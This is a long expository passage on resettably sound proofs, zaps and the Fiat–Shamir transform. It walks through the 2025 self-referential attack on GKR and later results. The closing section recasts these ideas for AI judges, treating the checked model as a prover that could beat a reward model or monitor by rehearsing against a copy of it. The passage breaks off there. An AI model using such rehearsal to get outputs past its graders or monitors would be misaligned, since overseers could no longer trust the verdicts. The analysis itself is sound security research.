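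The key must also stay secret. A prover that has it can compute every challenge itself and discard messages whose challenges it can't answer, without contacting the verifier. If the prover can get a false claim accepted only on one particular 40-bit challenge, it needs about 2^40 tries on average to find a suitable message. That would take about 35 years through the verifier at a thousand sessions a second, but only about 30 hours on the prover's own computer at ten million tries a second.

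Longer challenges don't guarantee safety either, because a pseudorandom function only has to look random to someone without the key. Any such function can be changed to output all zeros whenever its input contains the key. A prover without the key would almost never find such an input, so the changed function is still pseudorandom. But a prover with the key can include it in its first message and get an all-zero challenge. In Blum's protocol, it could prepare 128 correct copies of the graph and open them all.

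On the virtual machines that Ristenpart and Yilek studied, an attacker who can only restart the machine from a snapshot is carrying out a resetting attack, but one who can read the snapshot file may find the key in it, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Because the guarantee depends on the key being secret, protocols that replace the key with a public hash function need a different security argument.

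### Zaps

Some protocols are resettably sound without a key or any modification. *Zaps and Their Applications*, by Dwork and Naor, introduced a two-message proof called a zap. The verifier sends a random string, the prover replies with a proof, and the verifier decides from the claim, the string and the proof alone. Even in a single session, the prover sees all the verifier's coins before it sends anything, so it learns nothing new by resetting the verifier. As Barak and colleagues observe, a zap is therefore resettably sound by definition, even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

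A zap uses enough random bits that, for almost every string the verifier could send, no false claim has a proof that would pass, so knowing the string doesn't help a prover cheat. A spot check is different because it always leaves some claims unchecked, and a prover that knew the sample could put its false claims there.

Dwork and Naor build a zap from a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, which is a single message from the prover that works if both parties share a random string they can trust. In a zap they have no such string. If the verifier chose the string, it might pick one that makes an honest proof leak the prover's secret. A prover that could choose freely could use the simulator to produce a string together with a fake proof that passes.

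The verifier and the prover therefore both contribute to the choice of shared string. The verifier sends m random blocks, each as long as one shared string. The prover chooses a single string and combines it with every block by flipping the block's bits wherever the string has a 1. It then sends its string and m proofs, one for each combined string, and the verifier accepts only if all the proofs pass.

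The soundness argument starts with a fixed false claim and a fixed prover's string. The combined strings are still random and independent, because the verifier's blocks are. If each allows a fake proof with probability at most q, all m do so with probability at most q^m. For claims of n bits and blocks of b bits, there are at most 2^(n+b) pairs of a false claim and a prover's string. The probability that the verifier's message allows cheating for at least one pair is therefore at most 2^(n+b)·q^m.

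For example, if claims are 1,000 bits long, blocks are 10,000 bits long and q = 2^−100, then using 111 blocks gives a bound of 2^11,000 × 2^−11,100 = 2^−100. The verifier's message is then 1.11 million bits long.

Since the bound covers all claims of that length at once, the verifier can draw its message once and use it for every prover and every session. It risks drawing a bad message only once, but a bad message leaves it vulnerable until it draws another. The same counting argument shows that, for each length, some message has no weakness, but it doesn't give a way to find one.

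Dwork and Naor could base their zaps on trapdoor permutations, scrambling functions that are hard to reverse without a secret. In *Statistical ZAP Arguments*, Badrinarayanan, Fernando and colleagues report that cryptographers have since built zaps from an assumption about bilinear maps and from program obfuscation.

Zaps protect the prover's secret less well than zero-knowledge proofs do. They are only witness-indistinguishable, so the verifier can't tell which of several valid certificates the prover used. If a claim has just one certificate, this property guarantees nothing. But zaps can keep this weaker protection when the prover is reset. Dwork and Naor have the prover derive its coins by applying a pseudorandom function to the verifier's message and the claim, and the resulting two-message proof withstands resets of both the prover and the verifier.

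## What resettable soundness cannot give

The keyed repair, in which the verifier derives its challenges from a secret key, is safe only against provers with feasible computing power, and zaps protect the prover's secret less well than zero-knowledge proofs do. Barak and colleagues proved that every resettably sound protocol has at least one of these weaknesses, except for problems that small circuits could solve without a prover, because the verifier's random tape has finite length. They also proved a second limit, which applies even to arguments and comes from the way cryptographers usually show that a protocol is zero-knowledge.

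### How a random tape runs out

A verifier with a 256-bit tape holds one of 2^256 possible tapes, and at first the prover can't tell which. Each session rules out the tapes on which the verifier would have behaved differently. Suppose the prover can always find a session that is certain to leave fewer than 99% of the remaining tapes. After k sessions, fewer than 2^256 × 0.99^k tapes remain. The true tape is always among them, so this bound must be greater than 1, which limits k to about 17,700, or about 69 sessions for each bit of tape.

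When no such session is left, Barak and colleagues call the record of past sessions critical. Whatever the prover does in the next session, at least 99% of the remaining tapes would make the verifier behave the same way. A prover with unlimited computing power can pick one of the remaining tapes at random and run the verifier on it privately. The live verifier will then behave as the private copy did with probability at least 0.99², or about 98%.

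Interaction adds little when the prover can predict the verifier. To show this, Barak and colleagues give both parties a critical record in advance and replace the next session with a short protocol:

1. The prover picks a random tape s from those that fit the record. It sends a transcript of the whole next session as the verifier would conduct it with s.
2. The parties pick a second tape r from the same set, using a procedure that keeps r almost random even if the prover cheats.
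3. The verifier accepts if the original verifier, with tape r, would have behaved as in the transcript and accepted.

If the claim is true, s and r usually lead to the same session, so the verifier accepts. If the claim is false, the prover has fixed its messages before anyone knows r, so it succeeds only as often as those messages would fool the original verifier on a random remaining tape. This happens rarely because the original protocol is resettably sound.

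One critical record serves all claims of the same length, but it may be very hard to find, so the result places every problem with a resettably sound proof in the class NP/poly. In this class, true claims have short certificates that a computer can check quickly with the help of an advice string, which may depend on the length of the claim but not on the claim itself. Interactive proofs with fresh coins reach all of PSPACE, which most researchers believe goes far beyond NP/poly, so resets take away most of what the verifier gained from interaction.

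Some claims without known certificates still have resettably sound proofs. Barak and colleagues note that any claim with a two-message public-coin proof has one. The parties only have to reduce the error until almost every verifier message works for all claims of a given length. Graph non-isomorphism is one such claim, although the familiar hidden-coin protocol for it fails under resets.

The limit is much tighter for proofs that are also zero-knowledge, because a computer given two tapes, s and r, as advice can decide whether a claim is true without a prover or a certificate. Both tapes come from the set that fits a critical record. The computer runs the zero-knowledge simulator on a verifier that uses s, then checks whether the resulting transcript would also have convinced the verifier with tape r. It usually would if the claim is true, but rarely if the claim is false, since a prover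 could otherwise convince the verifier of false claims by running the simulator itself and sending the messages it produced.

If there were a resettably sound zero-knowledge proof for Hamiltonian cycles, some fixed advice for each graph size would make it easy to tell which graphs contain a Hamiltonian cycle. Most researchers think this is very unlikely. Barak and colleagues believe that both limits hold even without the advice strings, but they did not prove it. Because of these limits, they built arguments instead of proofs.

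### Why a secret key still works

The verifier's challenges also determine its key, after far fewer sessions than the bound of 17,700 suggests. Suppose the verifier in Blum's protocol derives 128-bit challenges from a 256-bit key. The prover opens three sessions with arbitrary tables, records the challenges and abandons the sessions. A wrong key would match all 384 bits with probability 2^−384. There are only 2^256 keys, so almost certainly just one fits.

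The prover still has to find that key. If it tried a trillion keys a second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10^57 years. A prover with unlimited computing power could do it, then search for tables whose challenge it could answer. Against provers with feasible computing power, the protection depends on there being no much faster method.

The definition of a pseudorandom function guarantees nothing against machines that take longer than polynomial time. As Deng and Lin state it in *Resettable Zero Knowledge in the Bare Public-Key Model under Standard Assumption*, no probabilistic polynomial-time machine that queries the function can distinguish it from a truly random one with an advantage of 1/p(n), for any polynomial p, once the key length n is large enough.

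A longer tape would not turn the argument into a proof. A resetting attack can use any polynomial number of sessions, so the prover can always run more sessions than the tape has independent coins for. A device that permitted only a known number of restarts would not have this problem, because its tape could hold enough independent coins for all of them.

### The simulator as a cheating prover

The second limit would remain even if cryptographers had perfect pseudorandom functions. The zero-knowledge simulator for Blum's protocol guesses the verifier's challenge and prepares a table for it. If the verifier sends the other challenge, the simulator rewinds it and tries again, so it prepares two tables on average. For 40 copies run one after another, it needs about 80 tables. A resetting prover needs the same number to cheat in all 40, because it follows the same procedure.

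Parallel repetition makes both the attack and the simulation infeasible. With 128 copies in parallel, a simulator that guesses and rewinds would need about 2^128 attempts, as would the attacker.

Barak and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about black-box simulators. A black-box simulator uses the verifier's program only by running it on inputs of its choice. Barak explains in *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (2008) that knowing the verifier's coins doesn't help such a simulator, because a dishonest verifier can generate its coins with a pseudorandom function built into its program.

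Suppose a protocol is resettably sound and also has a black-box simulator. Anyone can then test a claim like this:

1. Toss coins to fill the verifier's random tape.
2. Run the simulator, and let the honest verifier with that tape answer its queries.
3. Conclude that the claim is true if the verifier accepts in the last session.

If the claim is true, the simulator has to produce a session that looks like a real one, which the verifier would accept. If the claim is false, the simulator is a resetting prover with feasible computing power, so the verifier almost never accepts. Checking whether the verifier accepts the simulator's session therefore tests the claim without a certificate or a prover. This puts the problem in BPP, the class of problems that a computer with random coins can decide quickly with a small error.

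Leonid Reyzin independently proved that the conflict remains when verifiers register public keys in advance. The conflict also explains an older result by Goldreich and Krawczyk, that only problems in BPP have constant-round public-coin arguments with negligible error and a black-box simulator. If a problem outside BPP had such an argument, the verifier could derive its coins from the conversation, and the protocol would be resettably sound for any claim fixed in advance. The test above would then decide the problem.

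This result left few protocols to repair in 2001. Until that year, nobody had a constant-round public-coin protocol that was zero-knowledge for any problem outside BPP.

### A simulator that uses the verifier's code

Barak built a simulator that does more with the verifier's program than run it. His protocol builds on a technique of Feige, Lapidot and Shamir, in which the prover shows that either the claim is true or the prover knows a trapdoor. A prover in a live session must have no feasible way to get the trapdoor, but the simulator must have it. In earlier protocols the simulator got the trapdoor by rewinding the verifier, while in Barak's the trapdoor is the verifier's code, which the simulator is given.

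Deng and Lin set out the protocol in four steps:

1. The verifier sends a random hash function, which compresses strings of any length to n bits.
2. The prover hashes a string of zeros and sends a commitment to the result.
3. The verifier sends a string r of n random bits.
4. The prover shows that at least one of two statements is true. One is the original claim. The other is that the commitment contains the hash of a program that outputs r when it receives the commitment as input.

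The argument in step 4 is witness-indistinguishable, so the verifier can't tell which statement the prover relied on. An honest prover uses its certificate for the original claim.

A prover with a false claim has to make the second statement true, so it must commit to a program before it sees r. That program gives one output for that commitment, and the verifier's random string matches it with probability 2^−n. The prover could get around this by finding two programs with the same hash and choosing between them after seeing r. The protocol therefore needs collision-free hash functions, for which finding such a pair is infeasible.

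The simulator has the code of the dishonest verifier, including its coins. It commits to the hash of that code instead of a string of zeros. The string r is the verifier's reply to the commitment, so it is exactly what the code outputs when given the commitment. This makes the second statement true, and the simulator can complete step 4 without a certificate or rewinding. Researchers had thought that using a verifier's code in any way other than running it would require reverse-engineering it, but Barak's simulator only needs to have the code.

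No single polynomial limits the running time of every dishonest verifier, so an ordinary argument for NP doesn't cover the second statement. Barak uses a universal argument, which can handle computations longer than any fixed polynomial.

The protocol uses public coins and a constant number of rounds, so Barak and colleagues could apply their repair to it. They concluded that every problem in NP has a constant-round resettably sound zero-knowledge argument if collision-free hash functions exist.

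Being able to rerun the verifier at will doesn't give a resetting prover the trapdoor. The prover would need a program that outputs the right r for a new commitment. Against the repaired verifier, that program would have to compute the pseudorandom function without its key, and no feasible number of queries makes this possible.

A prover that obtained the key could do what the simulator does. It would write a program containing the key, commit to the program's hash and get any false claim accepted on its first attempt. It would not need to search for suitable tables, as it still would after learning the key in Blum's protocol with 128 parallel copies and a typical pseudorandom function, because anyone who can compute the verifier's replies can also use the feature that makes this protocol zero-knowledge.

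### Smart cards that prove knowledge

The same conflict arises on the prover's side when a smart card proves that it knows a secret. Under the standard definition of a proof of knowledge, the extractor only runs the prover repeatedly, and a verifier that resets the card can do that too. Therefore, no scheme can satisfy both this definition and the standard definition of resettable zero knowledge for a problem outside BPP.

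Barak and colleagues changed the definition of knowledge to give the extractor the prover's program, an advantage over the attacker, who can only run the card. To use this advantage, they had to solve a problem in the protocol. A common way to protect a resettable prover is to make the verifier commit to its challenges at the start. This stops an attacker who resets the card from getting a second challenge answered for the same message, but it also stops the extractor from doing so.

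In their protocol, the verifier reveals the challenge without opening the commitment and gives a zero-knowledge argument that this is the challenge it committed to. The extractor can send a different challenge and simulate the argument. In a real run, the card checks the argument, so the card acts as its verifier. Because an attacker can reset the card, the argument has to be resettably sound.

This gave arguments of knowledge that stay zero-knowledge when the prover is reset, with a number of rounds that grows as a power of the logarithm of the claim's length. For the weaker guarantee of witness indistinguishability, a constant number of rounds was enough. Deng and Lin later used the same component in the setting where verifiers register public keys. Their protocol takes a constant number of rounds, protects a resettable prover, and stays sound when a cheating prover runs many sessions at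 once. It assumes only that polynomial-time attackers can't find hash collisions, whereas earlier protocols with these properties relied on security against attackers with much more running time.

### Resetting both parties

Barak and colleagues left open whether a protocol could be resettably sound and also stay zero-knowledge when the verifier resets the prover. Zaps were already secure against resets of both parties, but they guaranteed only witness indistinguishability.

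*Resolving the Simultaneous Resettability Conjecture and a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Strategy* (Deng, Goyal and Sahai, 2009) presents the first such protocol. A verifier that can reset the prover can, in effect, nest sessions inside one another, and the simulator has to handle all of them. Earlier ways of using the verifier's code could make the simulator's work grow exponentially. Deng, Goyal and Sahai kept this work feasible by combining rewinding with the use of the code.

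Their protocol used zaps and therefore relied on the assumptions behind them. Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues showed in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions* (2013) that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are enough to build such a protocol without zaps. Zero-knowledge arguments for problems that are hard on average can't exist without one-way functions.

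The method exploits the conflict between resets and simulation. Theorists had proved that black-box simulators fail against certain verifiers that run many sessions in particular patterns. A resetting prover has the same power as a black-box simulator, so a verifier that defeats the simulator can also defeat the prover. Chung and colleagues therefore copied the verifiers' behavior from those proofs. They run many copies of a protocol in parallel, and in each round every copy of the verifier applies a pseudorandom function to the conversation to decide whether to stop early and accept.

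With the right number of copies and stopping probability, the combined protocol withstands a limited number of resets. Overlapping the copies in a particular schedule raises that limit above every polynomial. The protocol remains witness indistinguishable after these changes. Chung and colleagues then replace the zaps in the 2009 construction with this protocol.

Other work made it more efficient to protect the verifier alone. *4-Round Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge* (Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2014) reduced the protocol to four messages. *Resettably Sound Zero-Knowledge Arguments from OWFs* (Ostrovsky, Scafuro and Venkitasubramaniam, 2014) gives a constant-round construction that uses a one-way function only as a black box, so the parties call the function but never have to prove anything about its internal workings.

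*Resettably-Sound Resettable Zero Knowledge in Constant Rounds* (Chongchitmate, Ostrovsky and Visconti, 2017) reduced the number of rounds to a constant for resets on both sides, but required a much stronger assumption, indistinguishability obfuscation. Such obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally long programs with the same behavior was the original.

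| Year | Construction | Who can be reset | Rounds | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Barak and colleagues | Verifier | Constant | Collision-free hash functions |
| 2009 | Deng and colleagues | Both | Polynomial | Zaps, collision-free hash functions, one-to-one one-way functions |
| 2013 | Chung and colleagues | Both | On the order of k^ε for security parameter k, with any fixed ε > 0 | One-way functions |
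| 2014 | Chung and colleagues | Verifier | Four messages | One-way functions |
| 2014 | Ostrovsky and colleagues | Verifier | Constant | One-way functions, black-box use only |
| 2017 | Chongchitmate and colleagues | Both | Constant | Indistinguishability obfuscation, collision-free hash functions, one-way permutations |

All of these results concern ordinary computers. Bitansky, Kellner and Shmueli studied a stronger attacker in *Post-quantum Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge* (2021). The verifier's tape is again fixed, but the prover has a quantum computer and can query the verifier in superposition, sending a combination of many possible messages at once. The proof that the keyed repair works doesn't carry over directly. It compares each new conversation with a record of earlier ones and forwards a few chosen messages to a real verifier. Both steps require reading messages, and reading a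 message in superposition generally disturbs it.

### What a reset always allows

Resets also matter outside proofs. Goyal and Sahai showed in *Resettably Secure Computation* (2009) that two parties can compute any feasible function of their private inputs even if one can reset the other. Their simulator also has to use the attacker's code, because resettably sound zero-knowledge is a special case of the task.

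The guarantee is that a user who resets a smart card learns nothing beyond what repeated honest runs would have revealed. For some functions, repeated honest runs already reveal too much. In Yao's millionaires' problem, two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. If the card holds a whole number of dollars below a billion, a user who resets it and enters a new amount each time can find the exact number in 30 comparisons. No protocol can prevent this, since each run is honest.

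Other functions remain useful under the same conditions. Goyal and Sahai give the example of a card that signs any message that satisfies some condition, without seeing the message. Resetting the card lets its holder sign more messages of the permitted kind, but doesn't reveal the signing key. Goyal and Sahai also describe a fallback for devices that are supposed to limit the number of runs. The protocol gives the usual guarantee for a single run unless someone resets the device, and an attacker who does reset it gains only further runs with inputs of its choice.

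## Proofs that stay sound when everyone has the verifier

A prover that can reset a verifier still has to run each attempt on that verifier, so the verifier's speed limits the search, and its owner can count the attempts or switch the verifier off. A prover that has a copy with the same random coins can instead compute the challenges and verdicts on its own machines, then send the live verifier only the one attempt it already knows will pass.

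Some verifiers always work under these conditions, because they hold no secret. Thousands of strangers may need to check the same published proof, as on blockchains that record cryptocurrency payments. They can't each interact with the prover, and a key they all shared wouldn't stay secret for long. A verifier that anyone can run is sound only if no proof of a false claim would pass, or if nobody can feasibly find one that would.

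### Absent proofs and hidden ones

Each line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a program can check the proof line by line without tossing any coins. If the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and the program applies them correctly, then it never accepts a proof of a false claim. A prover can run the program a trillion times in advance and still won't find a proof of a false claim that it accepts. The same is true of checking a Hamiltonian cycle, and exact checkers for AI outputs also rely on this property.

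A verifier that uses no randomness can handle only claims that have short certificates. It generally has to read the whole certificate, which may reveal a secret. Protocols that avoid these limitations usually accept some proofs of false claims, and they depend on those proofs being hard to find.

### A public hash in place of the verifier

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to do without the live verifier in a public-coin protocol. Their method, the Fiat–Shamir transform, derives the challenges from the conversation, as the keyed repair does, but with a public hash function instead of a secret key. The outputs look random, but anyone can compute them. For Blum's protocol with 128 parallel copies, the prover does the following:

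1. It commits to 128 tables.
2. It hashes the graph together with all the commitments and uses the 128 output bits as the challenge.
3. It opens the commitments that the challenge calls for and publishes everything.

Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the openings. As *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* puts it, the prover runs the protocol by itself with a deterministic copy of the verifier. The copy has the same coins as the live verifier because both apply the same hash to the same message.

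A prover with a false claim can still answer only one of the 2^128 challenges for any set of tables. But it can now prepare the tables for one challenge, compute the hash, and start again with new commitments if the hash gives a different challenge. Proofs of the false claim that would pass certainly exist. If the graph has 100 vertices and each commitment uses 128 random bits, the prover can commit to the same tables in about 2^163,840,000 ways, and about one in 2^128 of them leads to the challenge it prepared for. The protocol is therefore only an argument, and it is safe because the search takes too long.

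The table gives the average time a search takes at a billion hashes a second on each machine.

| Chance that one attempt passes | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−40 | 18 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 2^−60 | 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 2^−80 | 38 million years | 38 years |
| 2^−128 | 10^22 years | 10^16 years |

A soundness error of 2^−40 is small enough when a prover gets one live attempt, but useless when it can rehearse against a copy of the verifier. Spot checks are even weaker. If a hash of a report with 10,000 claims selects the 300 that the verifier checks, a prover with 100 false claims needs about 21 rearrangements on average before one passes. That is the same number as against a fixed hidden sample, but now the prover can try them in private. With 1,290 checks it needs about a million, which takes a millisecond of hashing. To reduce the chance that a given arrangement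 passes to 2^−128, the verifier would have to check about 5,850 of the 10,000 claims.

The attack on forty one-bit rounds of Blum's protocol also becomes private, and takes only about 80 hashes.

The hash also has to cover everything the prover could otherwise change later. If the sample depended only on the report's title, the prover would know before writing any claims which ones the verifier would check. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the same requirement for proofs that a machine-learning model produced a given output, where each challenge must depend on every earlier message from the prover. *VRMaaS* (2026) presents a prototype that proves the computations of a reward model, a learned judge that scores a language model's outputs. The prototype's hash covers the request, the commitment to the model's weights and the service's configuration, so the prover can't change any of them after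 seeing the challenge. Such a proof shows that the reward model computed its score correctly, but the score may still be wrong.

### What the random-oracle proof assumes

Cryptographers usually justify the transform in the random oracle model, which replaces the hash with a truly random function that everyone can query. In this model, a cheating prover can do no better than keep trying new queries. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* calculates that if one challenge in 2^256 would let the prover cheat, 2^50 queries succeed with probability at most about 2^−206.

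Real hash functions have short public programs, which a prover can use in ways other than running them on trial messages. In the early 2000s, theorists deliberately built protocols that were secure with random challenges but failed with every real hash function. Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine, for *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way", and engineers kept using the transform.

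*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) weakened that defence by attacking a protocol that nobody had designed to fail. The attack works with any hash function and doesn't require the prover to search.

### How the GKR protocol checks a computation

The protocol they attacked is based on GKR, a protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum. GKR lets a prover who has run a long computation convince a verifier of the result, while the verifier does much less work than the computation took. The parties write the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers, and the number of layers is the circuit's depth. The numbers come from a finite field, such as the remainders after division by a large prime.

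In the version under attack, the circuit can also take a secret input from the prover, called the witness. The prover claims that some witness makes the circuit produce the output y. A session runs as follows:

1. The prover commits to the witness and sends y.
2. The verifier picks a random point r. Both parties treat y as a description of a polynomial, and the claim about the whole output becomes a claim about the value of that polynomial at r.
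3. The parties work back through the circuit. In each layer, further random challenges turn a claim about one point into a claim about a point in the layer before it.
4. When they reach the input, the verifier checks the last claim directly, using the commitment for the part that concerns the witness.

If the output consists of two numbers, a and b, the polynomial in step 2 is the straight line with value a at 0 and b at 1. Suppose the true output is (5, 9) and the prover claims (5, 8). The two lines meet only at 0, so at any other point the prover must defend a false value. In a field with 2^128 elements, a random point is 0 with probability 2^−128.

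The prover has further chances to escape in the later layers, but they are small. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) bounds the error for the GKR steps by a constant times D·log S divided by the number of field elements, for a circuit of depth D and size S, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. For a circuit with a thousand layers, a billion gates and a field of 2^128 elements, that is about 2^−113, ignoring the constant, so a prover that could only retry would have no realistic chance of succeeding.

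### A circuit that computes its own check point

After the Fiat–Shamir transform, the point r is the hash of the public input, the claimed output, the commitment to the witness, and a short digest of the circuit. A prover that knew r in advance could choose a circuit whose true output matches the false one at r. But writing r into the circuit changes the digest, and writing it into the witness changes the commitment, so either way r changes too.

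Khovratovich and colleagues get around this by letting the circuit compute r for itself. Their circuit takes no public input, only a witness w, and does four things:

1. It treats w as the digest of some circuit.
2. It computes the commitment to w.
3. It hashes the digest, the output (0, 0) and the commitment. Call the result γ.
4. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two numbers in the output always differ by one, so no witness can make the circuit output (0, 0). The prover falsely claims that one does. It supplies the circuit's own digest as the witness, which it can compute once the circuit is finished. The circuit then hashes exactly what the verifier will hash, so γ equals r.

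Suppose the hash is 53. The true output is (53, 52), and its line, 53 − X, is zero at X = 53. The line for the claimed output, (0, 0), is zero everywhere. The verifier checks at 53, where the two lines agree, so the false claim about the output reduces to a true claim about a single value. The prover then follows the honest instructions, and the verifier always accepts.

The attack takes about as much work as an honest proof. A larger field or a longer hash wouldn't help, because the prover doesn't rely on a lucky challenge. If the verifier instead used fresh random coins to pick r after the prover had fixed everything, r would equal γ with probability 2^−128, and the same circuit would be harmless.

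The attack doesn't reveal a flaw in the hash function either. The proof in the random oracle model also remains valid, because a random function has no short program that a circuit could contain. Barak's simulator uses a short program in a similar way when it commits to the verifier's code. A prover would need the secret key to do this against the keyed repair, whereas a public hash gives every prover the equivalent of that key.

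Theorem 1 states the general result. Suppose a circuit of depth d_h can compute the hash and one of depth d_comm can compute the commitment. Then the transformed protocol is unsound for circuits of depth d_h + d_comm plus a small constant, provided the prover may choose the circuit after it knows the hash function. The depth condition only ensures that the circuit is deep enough to perform both computations.

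### Two programs with the same behavior

A thief would gain little from proving a false claim about a circuit that only hashes its own digest. Theorem 2 extends the attack to circuits that do useful work. For any suitable circuit C, any public input and any desired output y*, Khovratovich and colleagues construct a new circuit that gives the same output as C on every input, but they can still produce an accepted proof that the new circuit outputs y* on the chosen input.

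The new circuit first computes the real output, y. It then passes y, the desired output y*, and two numbers a and b to a small selector. The selector computes (a − b)·(y − y*) + y*, which equals y if a is one more than b, and y* if a equals b. The circuit sets a to γ and b to γ − 1, so the selector returns y whatever γ is.

The cheating prover pretends that a and b were both 0, which would make the selector return y*. GKR doesn't require the prover to commit to values in the middle of the computation, so the verifier checks the claimed values only at a point derived from the hash. The real and claimed values agree at that point if its first coordinate equals γ. To ensure this, the circuit simulates the proof up to that step, again using its own digest from the witness, and sets γ to that coordinate.

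Quanta Magazine illustrates the danger with a program that grades homework. A student could replace it with a program that gives every set of answers the same grade as the original, hand in wrong answers, and still prove that the program had output "correct". Comparing the two programs on test inputs would show no difference. Any guarantee for the transformed protocol therefore has to depend on how a circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

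### Choosing the circuit after the hash

Both constructions contain the code of the hash function, so the prover has to choose its circuit after the hash is known. Soundness against such a prover is called adaptive. Non-adaptive soundness is weaker and covers only claims fixed before the hash is chosen.

Khovratovich and colleagues also sketch attacks on circuits fixed in advance. One such circuit simulates a general-purpose computer and runs whatever program it receives as its witness. The prover supplies a program that reconstructs its own code and computes the challenge from it. The attack works for any feasible hash and commitment scheme, but it is impractical because the circuit has to be very deep.

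A second version uses a fixed circuit that evaluates a smaller circuit described in the witness. It needs a commitment scheme in which the commitment to two pieces of data is the sum of their separate commitments, as in many schemes in use. The prover computes the commitment to the smaller circuit beforehand and passes it in as ordinary data, where it serves as the digest. The copy of the hash function is in the witness, so searching the fixed circuit would not reveal it.

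### Making the hash too hard for the circuit

The most direct countermeasure is to accept only circuits too weak to compute the hash. Designers could use a deeper hash function, or make the prover commit to some intermediate values so that each circuit is shallower. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on a protocol with such limits, but they leave open whether the limits make it secure. According to Quanta Magazine, Polyhedra, which sells a version of the proof system called Expander, released a patch based on their suggestions soon after they notified the company.

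*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) calls this countermeasure highly impractical. The verifier has to compute the hash too, so a hash that is too hard for the circuit to compute makes checking the proof take more work than running the computation. The countermeasure is particularly awkward when one proof certifies that another is valid, because the circuit then has to do the verifier's work, including the hashing.

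One proposal uses a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. The prover hashes its first message to get the puzzle, solves it, then hashes the message and the solution together to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit has gates, so the circuit can't compute its own challenge. The prover can't put the solution into the witness either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to the witness.

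A Bitcoin-style puzzle, which asks for an input whose hash begins with many zeros, would be too weak. If solving it takes a million steps on average, a single guess works one time in a million, so a prover could retry until the guess in its circuit was right. Arnon and Yogev instead make the solver build a large tree of hashes and reveal randomly selected leaves. About half the hashes in the tree are leaves, so a solver that has done at most a quarter of the work has computed at most half the leaves. The probability that 128 randomly selected leaves are all among them is at most 2^−128.

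They prove their transform secure in a model where circuits may call the random hash function, so that the model covers the known attack. The proof applies to three-message protocols. GKR has many more messages and also doesn't fit the model for another reason, so they offer the result only as evidence that the transform is secure for GKR. The new transform is still insecure for some contrived protocols.

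### Results since the attack

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack beyond GKR to systems in which the prover describes a computation as a program and software converts the program into a set of equations to be proved. If the first challenge depends only on the program, the program can compute that challenge and generate equations for which a transcript prepared in advance will pass. This breaks variants of the Spartan and Aurora proof systems when the conversion software is flexible enough. Fenzi also proves that making the first challenge depend on the generated equations removes this extra weakness, because a program that tailors the equations to a challenge then also changes the challenge. The system is then as sound as the same protocol for equations that no program generated, but the soundness of that protocol still needs its own justification.

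Other results show that the transform can be safe with a real hash function. Yael Kalai said in an interview with Communications of the ACM that she and three colleagues had proved it sound for the GKR protocol under standard assumptions. The protocol that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked extends GKR with a commitment to a secret witness. Arnon and Yogev note that such soundness proofs use specially built hash functions, which are often too slow for practical systems.

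In a construction by Silvio Micali, the prover commits to a long proof and a hash selects the few places that the verifier reads. With some commitment schemes, no choice of hash makes this sound. *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) shows that the construction is sound with a suitable commitment scheme and an explicit hash, but only for claims fixed in advance. So far, the commitment scheme it needs rests on strong assumptions.

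Machine-checked proofs can help with part of the problem. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) contains a proof that a program has checked line by line. But its analysis of GKR leaves out the Fiat–Shamir step, citing the 2025 attack on it, so that step still depends on an assumption. The Fiat–Shamir transform remains in wide use, and Orrù and Yun were still revising their draft specification for it, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2026), in November 2026.

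### Who writes the program

Cryptographers disagree about how much damage the attack could do. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), Bruce Schneier wrote that he didn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, since it extends a known problem to situations that are "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)". He also thought it made general security proofs for the transform impossible. Khovratovich and colleagues describe their target as standard and popular, and find the result very concerning.

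These views can be reconciled because the protocol is standard but the circuit is contrived, so the danger depends on who supplies the circuit. If the verifier's owner writes an ordinary circuit and outsiders only prove claims about it, the prover cannot insert the hash. A post to a cryptography mailing list, *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, suggests that the transformation may be safe as long as people choose the circuits independently of the hash, though its author wasn't sure. The attacks on general-purpose circuits show that this condition may not be enough, because the prover supplies the dangerous program to those circuits as data.

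Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that, in the near term, he worried more about bugs in implementations than about the attack. He thought users were unlikely to adopt a program containing the malicious code, because other programs would probably be more efficient. Canetti was more worried, since programmers often modify code for different systems, and an attacker could slip something into a program too complex to audit. Eylon Yogev predicted that the attack "could be easily used to actually steal money". Schneier and the researchers in Quanta all made their comments in 2025, before Fenzi extended the attack to systems in which the prover often writes the program. That extension makes the optimistic view harder to defend for such systems, unless they adopt the repair.

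When the verifier picks its coins at random during the interaction, the GKR steps have an error of around 2^−113, but after the transform a cheating prover succeeds on its first attempt. A low error against random challenges therefore doesn't make it safe to give the prover a copy of the verifier that uses the same coins. Giving out the copy is safe only if no false proof would pass, or if finding one is infeasible even for a prover that builds the verifier's code into the claim.

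## What counts as a copy of an AI judge

A private copy of a verifier is dangerous when it shares whatever decides the live verdict. A cryptographic verifier keeps its random bits on one tape, so it is easy to say whether a copy shares them. An AI judge here means any learned checker of a model's output, such as a reward model, a grader or a monitor, and the prover is the model whose output it checks. Instead of a single tape, a judge has several parts that could have turned out differently, and a copy may share only some of them.

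### The parts that could serve as coins
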